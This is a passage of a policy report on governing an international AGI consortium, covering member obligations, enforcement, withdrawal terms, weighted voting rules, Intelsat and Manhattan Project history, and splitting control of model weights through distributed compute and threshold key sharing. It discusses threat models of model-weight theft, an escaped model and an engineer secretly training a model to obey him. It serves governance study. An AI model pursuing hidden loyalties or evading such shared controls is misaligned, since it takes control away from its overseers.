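An incident channel would be useful whether or not China joined, because a member could use it to report a theft or an escaped model. But nobody is negotiating membership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so American membership is uncertain too. MacAskill's plan would therefore give up Taiwan's place as a founder for a Chinese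 membership that may never come. The founders could keep a place open for Taiwan until China gives a serious answer.

### What members owe and what outsiders receive

Members contribute money, goods or services, accept the limit on outside training runs and follow the organisation's other rules. In return they get a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy advanced AI chips, which the treaty text defines as Nvidia's H100 or better.

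MacAskill's equity split leaves a tenth of the project unfunded if each investor pays in proportion to its equity. For a $1 trillion project, the United States would pay $520 billion for its 52%, the other founders together would pay $150 billion, and later investors would pay up to $230 billion. MacAskill reserves the last 10% for countries in good standing, which do not have to invest, so nobody has agreed to pay the remaining $100 billion. If the investors covered it in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $578 billion in total. The treaty should settle who covers the gap before training starts, because if money runs short halfway through, the project's leaders will be tempted to sell access to customers they would otherwise refuse.

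To be in good standing, a non-member country must keep to the training limit and must not have launched cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against members. It may then buy access to some of the models and trade in AI products. It also gets part of the reserved equity, a fair share of newly valuable resources and commitments that AI will not be used to violate its sovereignty.

The equity would matter least to the countries that the consortium most needs to restrain. MacAskill proposes dividing half of the reserve equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries were in good standing and the project made $1 trillion in profit a year, a country of one million people would receive about $270 million a year, which could be a large sum for its government. China would receive about $9 billion, well under a thousandth of its yearly output. China can train a frontier model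 and a country of one million almost certainly cannot, so the money would mainly reward countries for not building something they could not build anyway.

Access to chips might be a stronger incentive, but the treaty text lets only members buy advanced ones. In November 2026 Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, under an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China followed the consortium's rules without joining, it could end up with less access to advanced chips than it already had. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, so even a better offer might not persuade it.

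The two conditions for good standing don't cover how a government uses the model. A ministry could buy access, use it to track dissidents and remain in good standing, unless the consortium's terms of service forbid this. The consortium could close this gap by adding a third condition that the government not use the model for persecution and that it accept checks on its account.

### Judging a breach and punishing it

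MacAskill proposes that members decide by a two-thirds majority whether a country is in good standing. The treaty text does not cover what happens if a vote falls short. The United States has more than a third of the votes, so it can block any decision. It can therefore protect a friendly government that has broken the rules if countries keep their standing by default, or withhold standing from any country if a vote is needed to confirm it.

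Belfield relies more on inspectors. He proposes an International AI Agency that would certify whether each country properly regulates its AI developers. Under a separate agreement, countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export them to any country without a certificate. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and auditors would check chips at random. If a country had imported 50,000 chips but the auditors could find only 35,000, the inspectors could ask its government to explain the missing 15,000, whatever its allies thought of it. The register would miss chips that the country made itself.

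The consortium could combine the two methods by having inspectors establish the facts and members vote only on the penalty. Officials from the accused country's closest ally would then find it harder to deny a breach, though they could still argue for leniency.

Once most goods and services depend on AI, the exclusion from AI-related trade that MacAskill proposes as a penalty could amount to an almost complete embargo. Members might hesitate to impose it on a major trading partner for a single unauthorised training run, and the partner might count on that. Smaller penalties would be more credible. The consortium could first stop chip sales, then withdraw access to its newest models, and restrict wider trade only if the breach continued.

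MacAskill lists the commitment that protects a country's sovereignty among the benefits of good standing, so a country that lost its good standing would also lose that protection. Members with enough votes could strip a rival of good standing and then launch an AI-assisted cyberattack on it without breaking the commitment. The ban on such attacks should protect every country, including those that break the rules.

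He says much less about members that break them. The treaty text has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and enforcement needs a two-thirds vote that the United States can block. If the United States itself were the offender, the other members would need a way to put pressure on it outside the voting system.

### Why the United States would accept limits

The United States has most of the leading AI companies and could try to build AGI alone. MacAskill argues that partners would make the project cheaper and easier to staff. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help if the result were complete American dominance. Some American researchers might also refuse to join a purely national project, or to accept its security rules, but be willing to work for an international one. Belfield adds that if several governments borrowed to fund the project, each would risk less money,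 and lenders might charge less interest because their risk would be spread across several borrowers.

Partners could also secure the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC uses them to make chips that American companies design. An agreement could give the project's orders priority, encourage both companies to expand and require better defences against hackers. Belfield notes that other allies can offer AI researchers (Britain and Canada) or plenty of energy for data centres (Canada, France and Scandinavia).

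Allies could also bargain by threatening to withhold the same resources. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to stop supplying chips and lithography machines, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or close their markets to American AI. He also lists threats to supply China instead, to build a rival while cutting corners on safety, and to attack American data centres. Carrying out some of these threats would cause the harm the consortium is meant to prevent. A government that threatened to sell model weights to China might win better terms, but it would also give its partners a good reason never to grant it access to the weights.

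MacAskill thinks the threats may not have to be very credible, because the limits he proposes are mild and leave the United States in charge of most decisions. But those limits would be hardest to accept in a crisis. A president could not run the model for a purpose that the other founders opposed, or train it to put American orders first. The United States would give up the option of using AGI unilaterally, which might be what its military wanted most.

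The pressure allies can apply also depends on what American leaders expect from AI. In one of MacAskill's two scenarios, they think AI will be as important as electricity, so sharing the cost is a relatively strong reason to cooperate. In the other, they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Allies who feared losing all their power might then make extreme threats, and he thinks the United States would accept larger costs. He considers the first scenario more likely, but thinks an international project is more likely in the second.

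The second scenario could also lead the United States to develop AGI alone. If American leaders expected AGI within a year and already had enough chips, a threat to withhold next year's chips would hardly worry them. The allies would do better to negotiate while the project still needed several more rounds of equipment. MacAskill proposes selling equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. At each stage, the other members could withhold their money and chips if the United States had broken its promises.

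### Whether the allies could go alone

According to Belfield, if the United States refused to include its allies, they could form their own project by combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, which could have formed the core of such a project.

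Belfield doubts that the allies would defy the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on it for their defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw its protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on Britain or France, and he finds both unlikely. The countries with the most control over the chip supply are therefore among those least able to defy the United States. Belfield calls an allied project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative", though he thinks the possibility gives the allies some leverage.

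Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that middle powers could pool their computers and concentrate on promising methods that don't require matching American spending. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, and they would have to want to move back. Even if they did, the partnership would start with a small fraction of American computing power.

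Funding so far supports Belfield's view, since the European Future AI Initiative's starting resources are about a hundredth of the sum he mentions. The allies could probably slow an American project by withholding equipment, but they could not soon replace the project. The threat to slow it is still serious while China is competing, although carrying out that threat would also hurt the allies if China then finished first.

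### How Britain and Canada lost their place in the Manhattan Project

Britain had a better chance to bargain with the United States over the atomic bomb in 1941 than later. Its research was ahead that summer, and in October President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and the programmes remained separate. The United States then entered the war and spent far more than Britain could.

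By the time the two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, the balance had shifted towards the United States. In the preamble, they acknowledged that "a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others only with each other's consent. They also agreed to restrict what they told anyone else (International Churchill Society, 2023). The United States gained a veto over Britain's postwar industrial and commercial use of atomic energy.

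Canada did not sign, but according to a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre, Roosevelt accepted Churchill's suggestion that a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, sit on the committee overseeing the project. Britain had a formal veto over using the bomb, but it consented to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945, so nobody learned whether the United States would have accepted a refusal.

Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April. The officials who had to carry out the agreement had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to a note in U.S. State Department records. The United States needed Britain much less once the bomb worked, and a later State Department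 summary dates a "new orientation" in the relationship to the bomb's success and the Japanese surrender.

Congress had never voted on the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. In 1946 it ended the remaining technical cooperation by passing the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information. President Truman signed the act on 1 August. In January 1948 a looser arrangement with limited sharing replaced the Quebec Agreement, and Britain gave up its veto.

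Britain built the bomb despite being excluded. Its scientists had brought home much of what they had learned, and it tested its first bomb in October 1952. It tested a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and the United States agreed to full cooperation again the next year. The exclusion gave the United States about six years before a friendly country also had the weapon, and it was a strong reason for Britain to build one.

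An AGI consortium could avoid some of these mistakes with little effort. Each member's legislature should approve the agreement and change any national law that conflicts with it, and every government should hold an authenticated copy. This would make it harder for a member to quietly repudiate the agreement, although a later legislature could still pass a law like the McMahon Act. The other members therefore also need to hold something that the strongest member will still want once the model works, such as a continuing role in supplying chips or a part of the key that nobody can run the model without.

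### How Khan took the centrifuge designs

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany enriched uranium together through Urenco, a company founded in 1971. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that reactors use as fuel, and further enrichment makes material for bombs. Urenco used gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the two main types of uranium. The three governments shared the technology with each other, but they also had to let contractors see it.

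Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked at FDO, a Dutch research laboratory in an engineering group contracted to build Urenco's centrifuges. His colleague Frits Veerman, a technician and photographer, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and saw sensitive documents in his home. Veerman reported his suspicions, but his superiors did not act on them, and he lost his job. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority did not recognise that he had been right until 2020.

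Khan passed centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which in July 1976 founded the enrichment laboratory that was later named after him. A network around him later supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's member governments could not expel Pakistan, because it had never joined. Choosing members carefully would not have helped much either, because Khan did not work for any member government or even directly for Urenco.

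MacAskill's conditions for good standing might not cover a similar theft. Khan did not launch a cyberattack, and a government that received stolen weights could use them without a large training run. Its rivals would have to argue that receiving them was "aggressive action". The treaty should name theft, along with knowingly receiving stolen weights or passing them on.

An AGI thief could also move faster than Khan, because stolen weights are ready to run. Pakistan still had to find materials, build centrifuges and make them work.

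The risk of a leak depends more on how many people see the secrets than on how many governments join. Suppose each person with full access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If three members each send 100 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 26%. If nine members each send 100, it is about 59%, but if they share 100 places between them, it is about 10%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and real leaks are not independent, because one bad contractor can expose everyone's secrets. Even so, the consortium could probably admit many members and still limit the risk by giving very few people full access.

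Most governments could follow the project through test results and on-site inspectors. Contractors should see only the parts they need, and warnings from their employees should reach an official outside the company, because the company has a commercial reason to ignore them. Giving only a small group full access would mean fewer potential thieves, but it would make it easier for that group to conspire. Its members should therefore come from several countries and report to different governments.

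### What a member keeps when it leaves

Belfield relies on the allies' freedom to withdraw, but MacAskill's treaty text has no withdrawal procedure. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but never ratified, provides default rules. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a member may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the member must give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers could argue for years over whether either exception applied, while the project continued training.

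The founders therefore need to write exit terms. If a member loses everything by leaving, smaller members will be afraid to object, and the threat to withdraw will protect nobody. If members can take a copy of the model when they leave, any of them can turn the joint project into a national one. The following terms would fall between these extremes.

| What the leaver has | What happens to it | Why |
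|---|---|---|
| Money invested | The consortium repays it over several years | A sudden repayment could stop safety work |
| Access to the service | It continues while the country is in good standing | The leaver has less reason to build a rival |
| Weights and training code | The leaver keeps no copy, and the others replace its part of the key | Nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy |
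| Staff knowledge | Staff keep their duty of secrecy and wait before joining a rival | Nobody can make them forget what they know |
| Freedom to train | The training limit binds the leaver for a fixed period | Leaving does not become a way to start racing |
| Computers on its soil | The consortium erases the weights before handing them over | The leaver gets the hardware without the model |

A notice period would give the consortium time to do this, but access to the most sensitive material should end on the day a member gives notice. Otherwise the member's engineers could spend twelve months copying it. The same terms should apply to a member that the others force out. A clause protecting only voluntary leavers would not have helped Britain, which did not choose to leave the Manhattan Project.

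The terms would work best for a country like Canada, whose departure would leave most of the computers and staff in place. They would be much weaker if the United States left, because half of the computers would be on its territory, most of the money would be American, and no other member could force it to erase the weights before taking over the buildings.

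## Setting the voting rules

A government cannot keep threatening to leave, so the consortium will settle most disputes by voting. The voting rules determine who can make the consortium act and who can block it, and members could abuse either power. For example, a majority might approve a cyberattack, or a government that had secretly copied the weights might veto an inquiry into the copying.

### What each rule blocks and permits

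Under a consensus rule, the consortium can act only if every member agrees. A majority could not turn the model against one of the members, or train it to favour their own countries over the rest. But any member could also block an investigation into itself, or hold up an urgent safety measure until the others gave it something unrelated, such as a new data centre.

If each member had one vote, any five of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes could carry a decision. The United States could not approve a misuse of the system alone, because its vote would count for no more than New Zealand's. However, five governments that together held less than a tenth of the shares could overrule the country that had paid for most of the project. A rival could also influence the consortium by bribing or threatening its five weakest members.

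Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to what they invest or how much they use the system. It reassures the largest investor and makes it harder for a few small members to take over. But a member with more than half the votes can pass any ordinary decision alone, including one that gives its own security services access to the model.

Belfield describes a compromise that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use, in which every member gets some votes for being a member and more for the money it contributes. If MacAskill's nine founders shared half the votes equally and the other half according to their equity, the United States would hold about 44%. It would need at least one partner to pass anything, and the other eight could outvote it only if they all agreed.

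A supermajority rule requires a fixed share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds, which makes decisions harder to pass. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with more than a third of the votes can veto a decision alone. The rule restrains the largest member only if that member has less than two thirds of the votes.

None of these rules protects a country that has no vote, so members must not be able to override the limits on how they may use the model, even by unanimous vote.

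### One government deciding, or two with vetoes

Belfield thinks that consensus, one vote per member and the IMF's mixed system each risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to consult its partners and then decide for itself. Consultation is quick and makes misuse harder to hide, but no ally could stop American officials who openly decided to use the model for mass surveillance.

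*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further in the other direction. Its draft treaty would restrict AI development rather than create a joint developer. It aims to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might later join. The council could adopt new measures only by consensus, and either government could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the scheme.

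The draft requires more agreement to start a training run than to pause one. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site inspectors representing both rival countries. If monitoring finds worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause without first asking the council.

The veto weakens this arrangement because the draft makes no exception for pauses. Read literally, the draft would let either government veto an order to pause its own training run. An AGI consortium could adopt the two-approval requirement for starting, but should exempt pauses from the veto.

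Belfield's consultation works best against a rogue official whom the American government would want to stop anyway. Scher and colleagues' vetoes also work against a government, but they let that government obstruct everything else. A consortium dominated by one country needs an arrangement between these two, like the one the international satellite organisation Intelsat had.

### How Intelsat gave the United States control but not a free hand

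President John F. Kennedy wanted a global satellite system partly to win a victory in the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that his officials also feared the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly serving only rich countries. In August 1962, Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which provided for a new private company, COMSAT. The company was set up on 1 February 1963 to build a global system in cooperation with other countries, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications companies and the public each owned half of it, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

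The American government kept the negotiations small because it wanted weighted voting and expected developing countries to prefer one vote per country. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964 and left the permanent terms for later.

The negotiators set the votes from estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and says that it could never fall below 50.5%, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the original members giving up theirs in proportion, which would reduce a 60.1% share to 49.9%.

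The annex in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) resolves the discrepancy. It gives the United States 61.0%, and 83% of that is 50.6%. The 49.9% figure may come from swapping two digits and starting from 60.1%. The error would matter because a country with 50.6% can win an ordinary vote without the partner it would need at 49.9%.

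Britain had 8.4% of the votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Any signatory with at least 1.5% had a seat on the governing committee, and smaller ones could combine their votes to share a seat. Nine of the nineteen original signatories had enough votes for a seat of their own.

The agreement required the committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most decisions, so the United States, with 61 points, could pass them alone once enough other members were present. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held, which meant 73.5. The other members held 39 points in total, so these decisions needed support from both the United States and other members.

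The fourteen included budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, the terms for new members and COMSAT's pay for managing the system. Including its pay was a sensible precaution, because COMSAT also cast the American vote and could otherwise have approved the amount itself.

Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points. If they sided with the United States, it needed only four more from Europe, and any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply them. The Europeans could therefore block a decision only if they stayed almost completely united.

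If the committee had not decided within sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches needed for the system's first phases. Canada, Australia and Japan could provide that margin without any European support. The margin did not fall for charges, amendments or the terms for new members, so Europe could only delay decisions on the first satellites but could keep blocking changes to the rules.

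A fixed margin becomes harder to meet as an organisation grows. If newcomers had taken the full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan together would have kept about 7.1 points, and the United States would have needed another partner even after sixty days. An AGI consortium that copied the Intelsat rule should work out in advance how each new group of members would change which majorities are possible.

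### What happened when the American share fell

The interim agreement called for permanent terms by the start of 1970. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, more than three years late. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

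The United States had expected to give up power, and accepted this because the choices it cared about most, above all the type of satellite, came early. It got the high-orbit satellites it wanted. The Europeans accepted a weak position at first because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink.

Allies in an AGI project should be warier of the same bargain. MacAskill's interim arrangements could last until five years after AGI, and by then the American lead might have grown. The United States would then have little reason to accept a lower share of the votes. The founders could instead write the reductions into the original treaty, for example by lowering the American cap to 45% after the second large training run and 40% after the third.

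By the 1990s, Intelsat faced competition from domestic and regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables. This forced its prices down in rich countries, and because it had to charge the same prices everywhere, poor countries paid less too. Rich countries lost interest, the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Voting rules last only as long as the members want to keep the organisation. If an AGI consortium were privatised, the model could pass to an owner who was not bound by the founders' votes, so the founders should treat such a sale as seriously as publishing the weights.

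Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept voting limits on a valuable technology, but it is much weaker evidence that the limits would hold in a crisis. According to Forethought, Intelsat's committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The Americans may have adjusted their proposals because they knew they needed support, or the members may have mostly agreed about satellites. In either case, no member could have used a telephone satellite to overpower the others.

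### Why two thirds might restrain nobody

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, an ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes and a major one needs two thirds. Votes follow the equity split: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders together, 10% for countries in good standing and 23% for later buyers. Companies get no votes.

The two-thirds rule seems to place a real limit on the United States. If all 100 points carry votes, a major decision needs about 66.7, which is 14.7 more than the United States has. The other eight founders together could make up the difference, bringing the total to 67, but the United States could also get the points it needs from later buyers, without the other founders.

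The result changes if some of the equity has no votes. MacAskill does not give the following totals, but they follow from his shares.

| Who votes | Voting points | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except companies, which have bought the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
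| Only the founders | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The draft does not make clear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. Their equity suggests it would, but the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If those countries had no votes, the project would begin in the situation shown in the last row of the table, because later investors buy their shares in stages. The United States could then choose the company that builds the model and set the limits on the model's behaviour before anyone else had enough votes to block either decision.

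The United States drops below two thirds of the vote only when more than 78 points carry votes. To reach that level, governments would have to buy just over one of the 23 points if the reserve carries votes, and more than 11 if it does not. The allies would therefore have a reason to prefer government buyers, while a president who wanted fewer constraints would have a reason to prefer companies.

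MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard that his draft treaty omits, which is that a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would have to persuade five other founders, however many points it held. Any four founders could block a decision, including the four that supply the chip industry. Without this clause, the allies might have no power over major decisions in the project's first years.

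Another remedy would be to copy Intelsat by setting the threshold at the largest member's votes plus a fixed margin, so that no member could ever meet it alone. Selling shares cannot weaken the requirement for six founders, but that requirement gives New Zealand as much blocking power as Japan. The treaty could include both rules, but this would make major decisions slower.

### Measuring power instead of counting votes

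A member's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest member can win with either of the others, but those two cannot win without it, so the member with 49 votes has no more influence than the member with one.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this. To calculate it, list every group of members with enough votes to win. For each member, count the winning groups that would lose if that member left. Each such case is called a swing, and a member's index is its own swings divided by everybody's:

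index of member *i* = swings of member *i* ÷ total swings of all members

In the example, the winning groups are the largest member with the second, the largest with the third, and all three together. The largest member has three swings and the others have one each. The three members' indices are therefore 60%, 20% and 20%, although they hold 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes.

A country with 52% of the votes has all the power under a simple majority, because a group wins if and only if it includes that country. The country therefore has a swing in every winning group, and no other member has a swing in any. Its index is 100%, while the other members each have an index of zero despite holding 48% of the votes between them.

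The next table applies the index to MacAskill's shares, assuming for simplicity that all 100 points carry votes and that each group votes together. In the last row, the United States has 40% of the votes, as in Intelsat after 1973, and the others divide the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before.

| Rule | United States | Other founders | Later buyers | Countries in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
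| Simple majority, US has 52% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds, US has 52% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Simple majority, US has 40% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Under the two-thirds rule, countries in good standing would have 10% of the votes but no power, because they could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Their votes and the United States' 52% would total only 62%, and the United States would already have enough votes with either of the other groups. Lowering the American share to 40% would help these countries more than requiring a supermajority does.

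The requirement for six founders changes the balance even more. Suppose only the founders vote, so that the United States has two thirds of the points by itself but still needs five partners. There are 93 winning groups. The United States has a swing in all of them, and each other founder has a swing in 35. So the American index is about 25%, and each other founder's is a little over 9%.

That figure understates American power. The index treats every group of members as equally likely to form, but New Zealand will side with Australia more often than chance would predict. It also ignores who writes the proposals. A government that runs the project every day can delay putting a choice to the others until only one option is practical. The index is mainly useful for identifying members whose votes can never affect the outcome, and the founders should check for them before signing.

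### Which decisions need more than a majority

A higher voting threshold, such as two thirds, is justified for decisions that members cannot easily reverse or that change who controls the system. Requiring it for every decision would make members spend time bargaining over routine matters such as catering contracts.

MacAskill's list of major decisions covers much of this. It includes choosing the developer, limiting the model's behaviour, deploying a model, releasing its weights, transferring the intellectual property to a company, refusing an applicant, judging a country's standing, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. His draft also requires a supermajority for the project's policy on which safeguards must be in place as the models become more capable.

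The text leaves out important decisions such as starting a training run, appointing the director and giving a particular army or police force access to a model already in service. These would presumably be ordinary decisions, so the United States could make them alone. A director who owed his job to one government might be slow to report that government's misuse. Founders using MacAskill's membership could divide the decisions as follows.

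| Decision | Votes needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine spending and hiring | A majority of shares | Members can correct a mistake cheaply |
| Starting a frontier training run or deploying a model | Two thirds of shares and six founders | The model may have dangerous new abilities |
| Appointing the director or changing whom the model obeys | Two thirds of shares and six founders | One person could gain control of the system |
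| Releasing the weights or selling the model | Two thirds of shares and eight founders | Nobody could take the weights back |
| Pausing a training run or service for 14 days | Three founders | A short pause usually does less harm than a dangerous system |
| Extending the pause | Five founders | A minority should not be able to stop the project for good |

The numbers are open to argument. A member accused of misuse should also lose its vote on the accusation, since otherwise the United States could always acquit itself. American negotiators would resist this, especially if the vote could lead to heavy penalties. They might accept it more easily if the United States lost only its vote on whether to open an inquiry and kept its vote on punishment.

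A rough calculation shows why six of nine may be a reasonable threshold. If each founder independently has a 90% chance of supporting a sound proposal and a 50% chance of supporting a doubtful one, the proposals pass with these probabilities.

| Founders who must agree | Sound proposal passes | Doubtful proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 99.9% | 50% |
| Six of nine | 99% | 25% |
| Eight of nine | 77% | 2% |
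| All nine | 39% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six halves the chance that the doubtful proposal passes and barely reduces the chance that a sound one does. Requiring all nine votes would block most sound proposals too. The percentages are invented, and the founders would not judge independently, because many would rely on the same American intelligence. If they all made the same mistake, raising the threshold would not help.

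### Why stopping should take fewer votes than starting

Under MacAskill's draft, the other members could not stop the United States from misusing the model even if they all voted together, because they would have 48 points and an ordinary decision needs more than 50. The United States, however, could withdraw a model that the others relied on, unless withdrawal counts as a deployment decision. A supermajority rule would make the problem worse if it applied to stopping a use of the model as well as starting one, since members would then need two thirds of the votes to end an abuse.

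Wrongly pausing a training run is usually less harmful than wrongly continuing one. If the consortium pauses a safe run for two weeks, it loses two weeks of work and some money. If it continues a run in which an engineer is secretly teaching the model to obey him, it may not get another chance to stop him. The founders can therefore tolerate some false alarms.

The founders should not tolerate too many false alarms. Suppose there are nine founders, and each has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless event for one. If any one of them could order a pause, the consortium would stop for 99.8% of real dangers, but also for 61% of harmless events. If five had to agree, it would almost never stop by mistake, but it would miss half of the real dangers. If three had to agree, it would stop for 91% of real dangers and about 5% of harmless events. These figures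 assume that the founders judge independently.

Three founders could also misuse a pause. They might stop the project to help a domestic company catch up, or demand contracts in return for letting it continue. The short time limit reduces what they can demand. The treaty should also forbid the same three governments from ordering another pause for the same reason, and require them to explain each pause in writing to every member.

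Once hospitals and power grids depend on the model, switching it off could kill people, so a pause should apply first to training, new customers or the abilities that prompted it. Essential services should keep running on an older version that the members have already tested.

The treaty also has to define "stopping" by a motion's effect rather than its wording. A motion to "stop the security review" would remove a safeguard, and a motion to "end the pause" would restart a dangerous run, so both should need the larger majority. The lower threshold should cover only decisions that reduce what the model can do or who can use it.

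### Deadlock and delay

Every veto makes it easier for a disagreement to paralyse the consortium. MacAskill says one advantage of his plan over a project led by the United Nations is a lower risk of stalemate, since a permanent member of the Security Council could block decisions in a UN project. His plan could still stall if four founders distrusted an American proposal and the United States refused to change it.

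Delay can use up the lead that gives a consortium time to be careful. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a sixty-day wait like Intelsat's uses up half that lead. Members might spend those weeks arguing about whether to let software companies use the model to repair their products. The founders could agree in advance that such defensive uses need only a simple majority.

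Some emergencies will require an even faster decision. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of computer clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft does not restrict emergency changes to those that tighten the rules. An AGI consortium should add this restriction, because otherwise a director could invoke an emergency to give the model more computers and weaken the checks on it.

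The effect of a deadlock also depends on the default that applies when no proposal passes. If a training run continues until the members vote to stop it, a government that wants it to continue only has to block that vote, whereas it would have to find supporters if the run needed fresh approval at set points. Requiring fresh approval is safer for training and new releases, but it would be a poor choice for the security budget, because a member could leave the weights unguarded by refusing to agree on next year's spending. Money for guards, inspectors and essential services should continue automatically at the previous year's level.

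Intelsat also limited bargaining over contracts. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, the managers had to try to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares. A similar rule would reduce what members of an AGI consortium could gain by withholding their votes. It would not help with a dispute over something more valuable, such as early access to the model for a country's armed forces.

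If the deadlock lasts, the strongest member may ignore the vote. Half of the computers in MacAskill's plan would be in the United States, and a US president who failed to persuade five other founders could send officials to start the training run anyway. The other members could prove he had broken the treaty, but their votes would stop the run only if the computers needed something he did not control.

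## Splitting control of the model weights and the computers

A government with the weights, the chips and a power supply on its own soil can ignore a vote. The consortium should therefore enforce its voting rules physically, by making the computers unable to run unless several governments cooperate.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would split control in three ways. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The founders would also encrypt the weights, "if technically feasible", and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

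### Half the computers abroad

Half the computers would be more than enough for the United States to run a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Moving the other half abroad cannot prevent an American takeover, but it would give the other founders a way to respond. Together they would have as many chips as the United States and eight keys, two more than they need, so they could run the same model on a similar scale. A president would therefore gain much less by seizing the American sites than if they were the only ones. The smaller hosts would each have even less to gain, since each would have only about 6% of the computers if the eight divided their half equally.

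The founders would first have to build most of this foreign half. According to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. MacAskill adds that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that expanding the supply would be easier there than in many of them. The project's managers would therefore be under constant pressure to open the American sites first. The treaty could forbid them to switch on new American capacity until matching capacity is ready abroad, though this would slow the project.

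### Sharing a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It is easier to divide the key among the founders than to divide the weights, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and the key would fit on a postcard.

Threshold key sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, lets a chosen number of holders recover the key without the others. If the key were simply cut into nine pieces, nobody could open the file again after one founder lost its piece. Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

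Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder gets its height at another point:

- The first holder gets f(1) = 8.
- The second gets f(2) = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0.
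- The third gets f(3) = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3.

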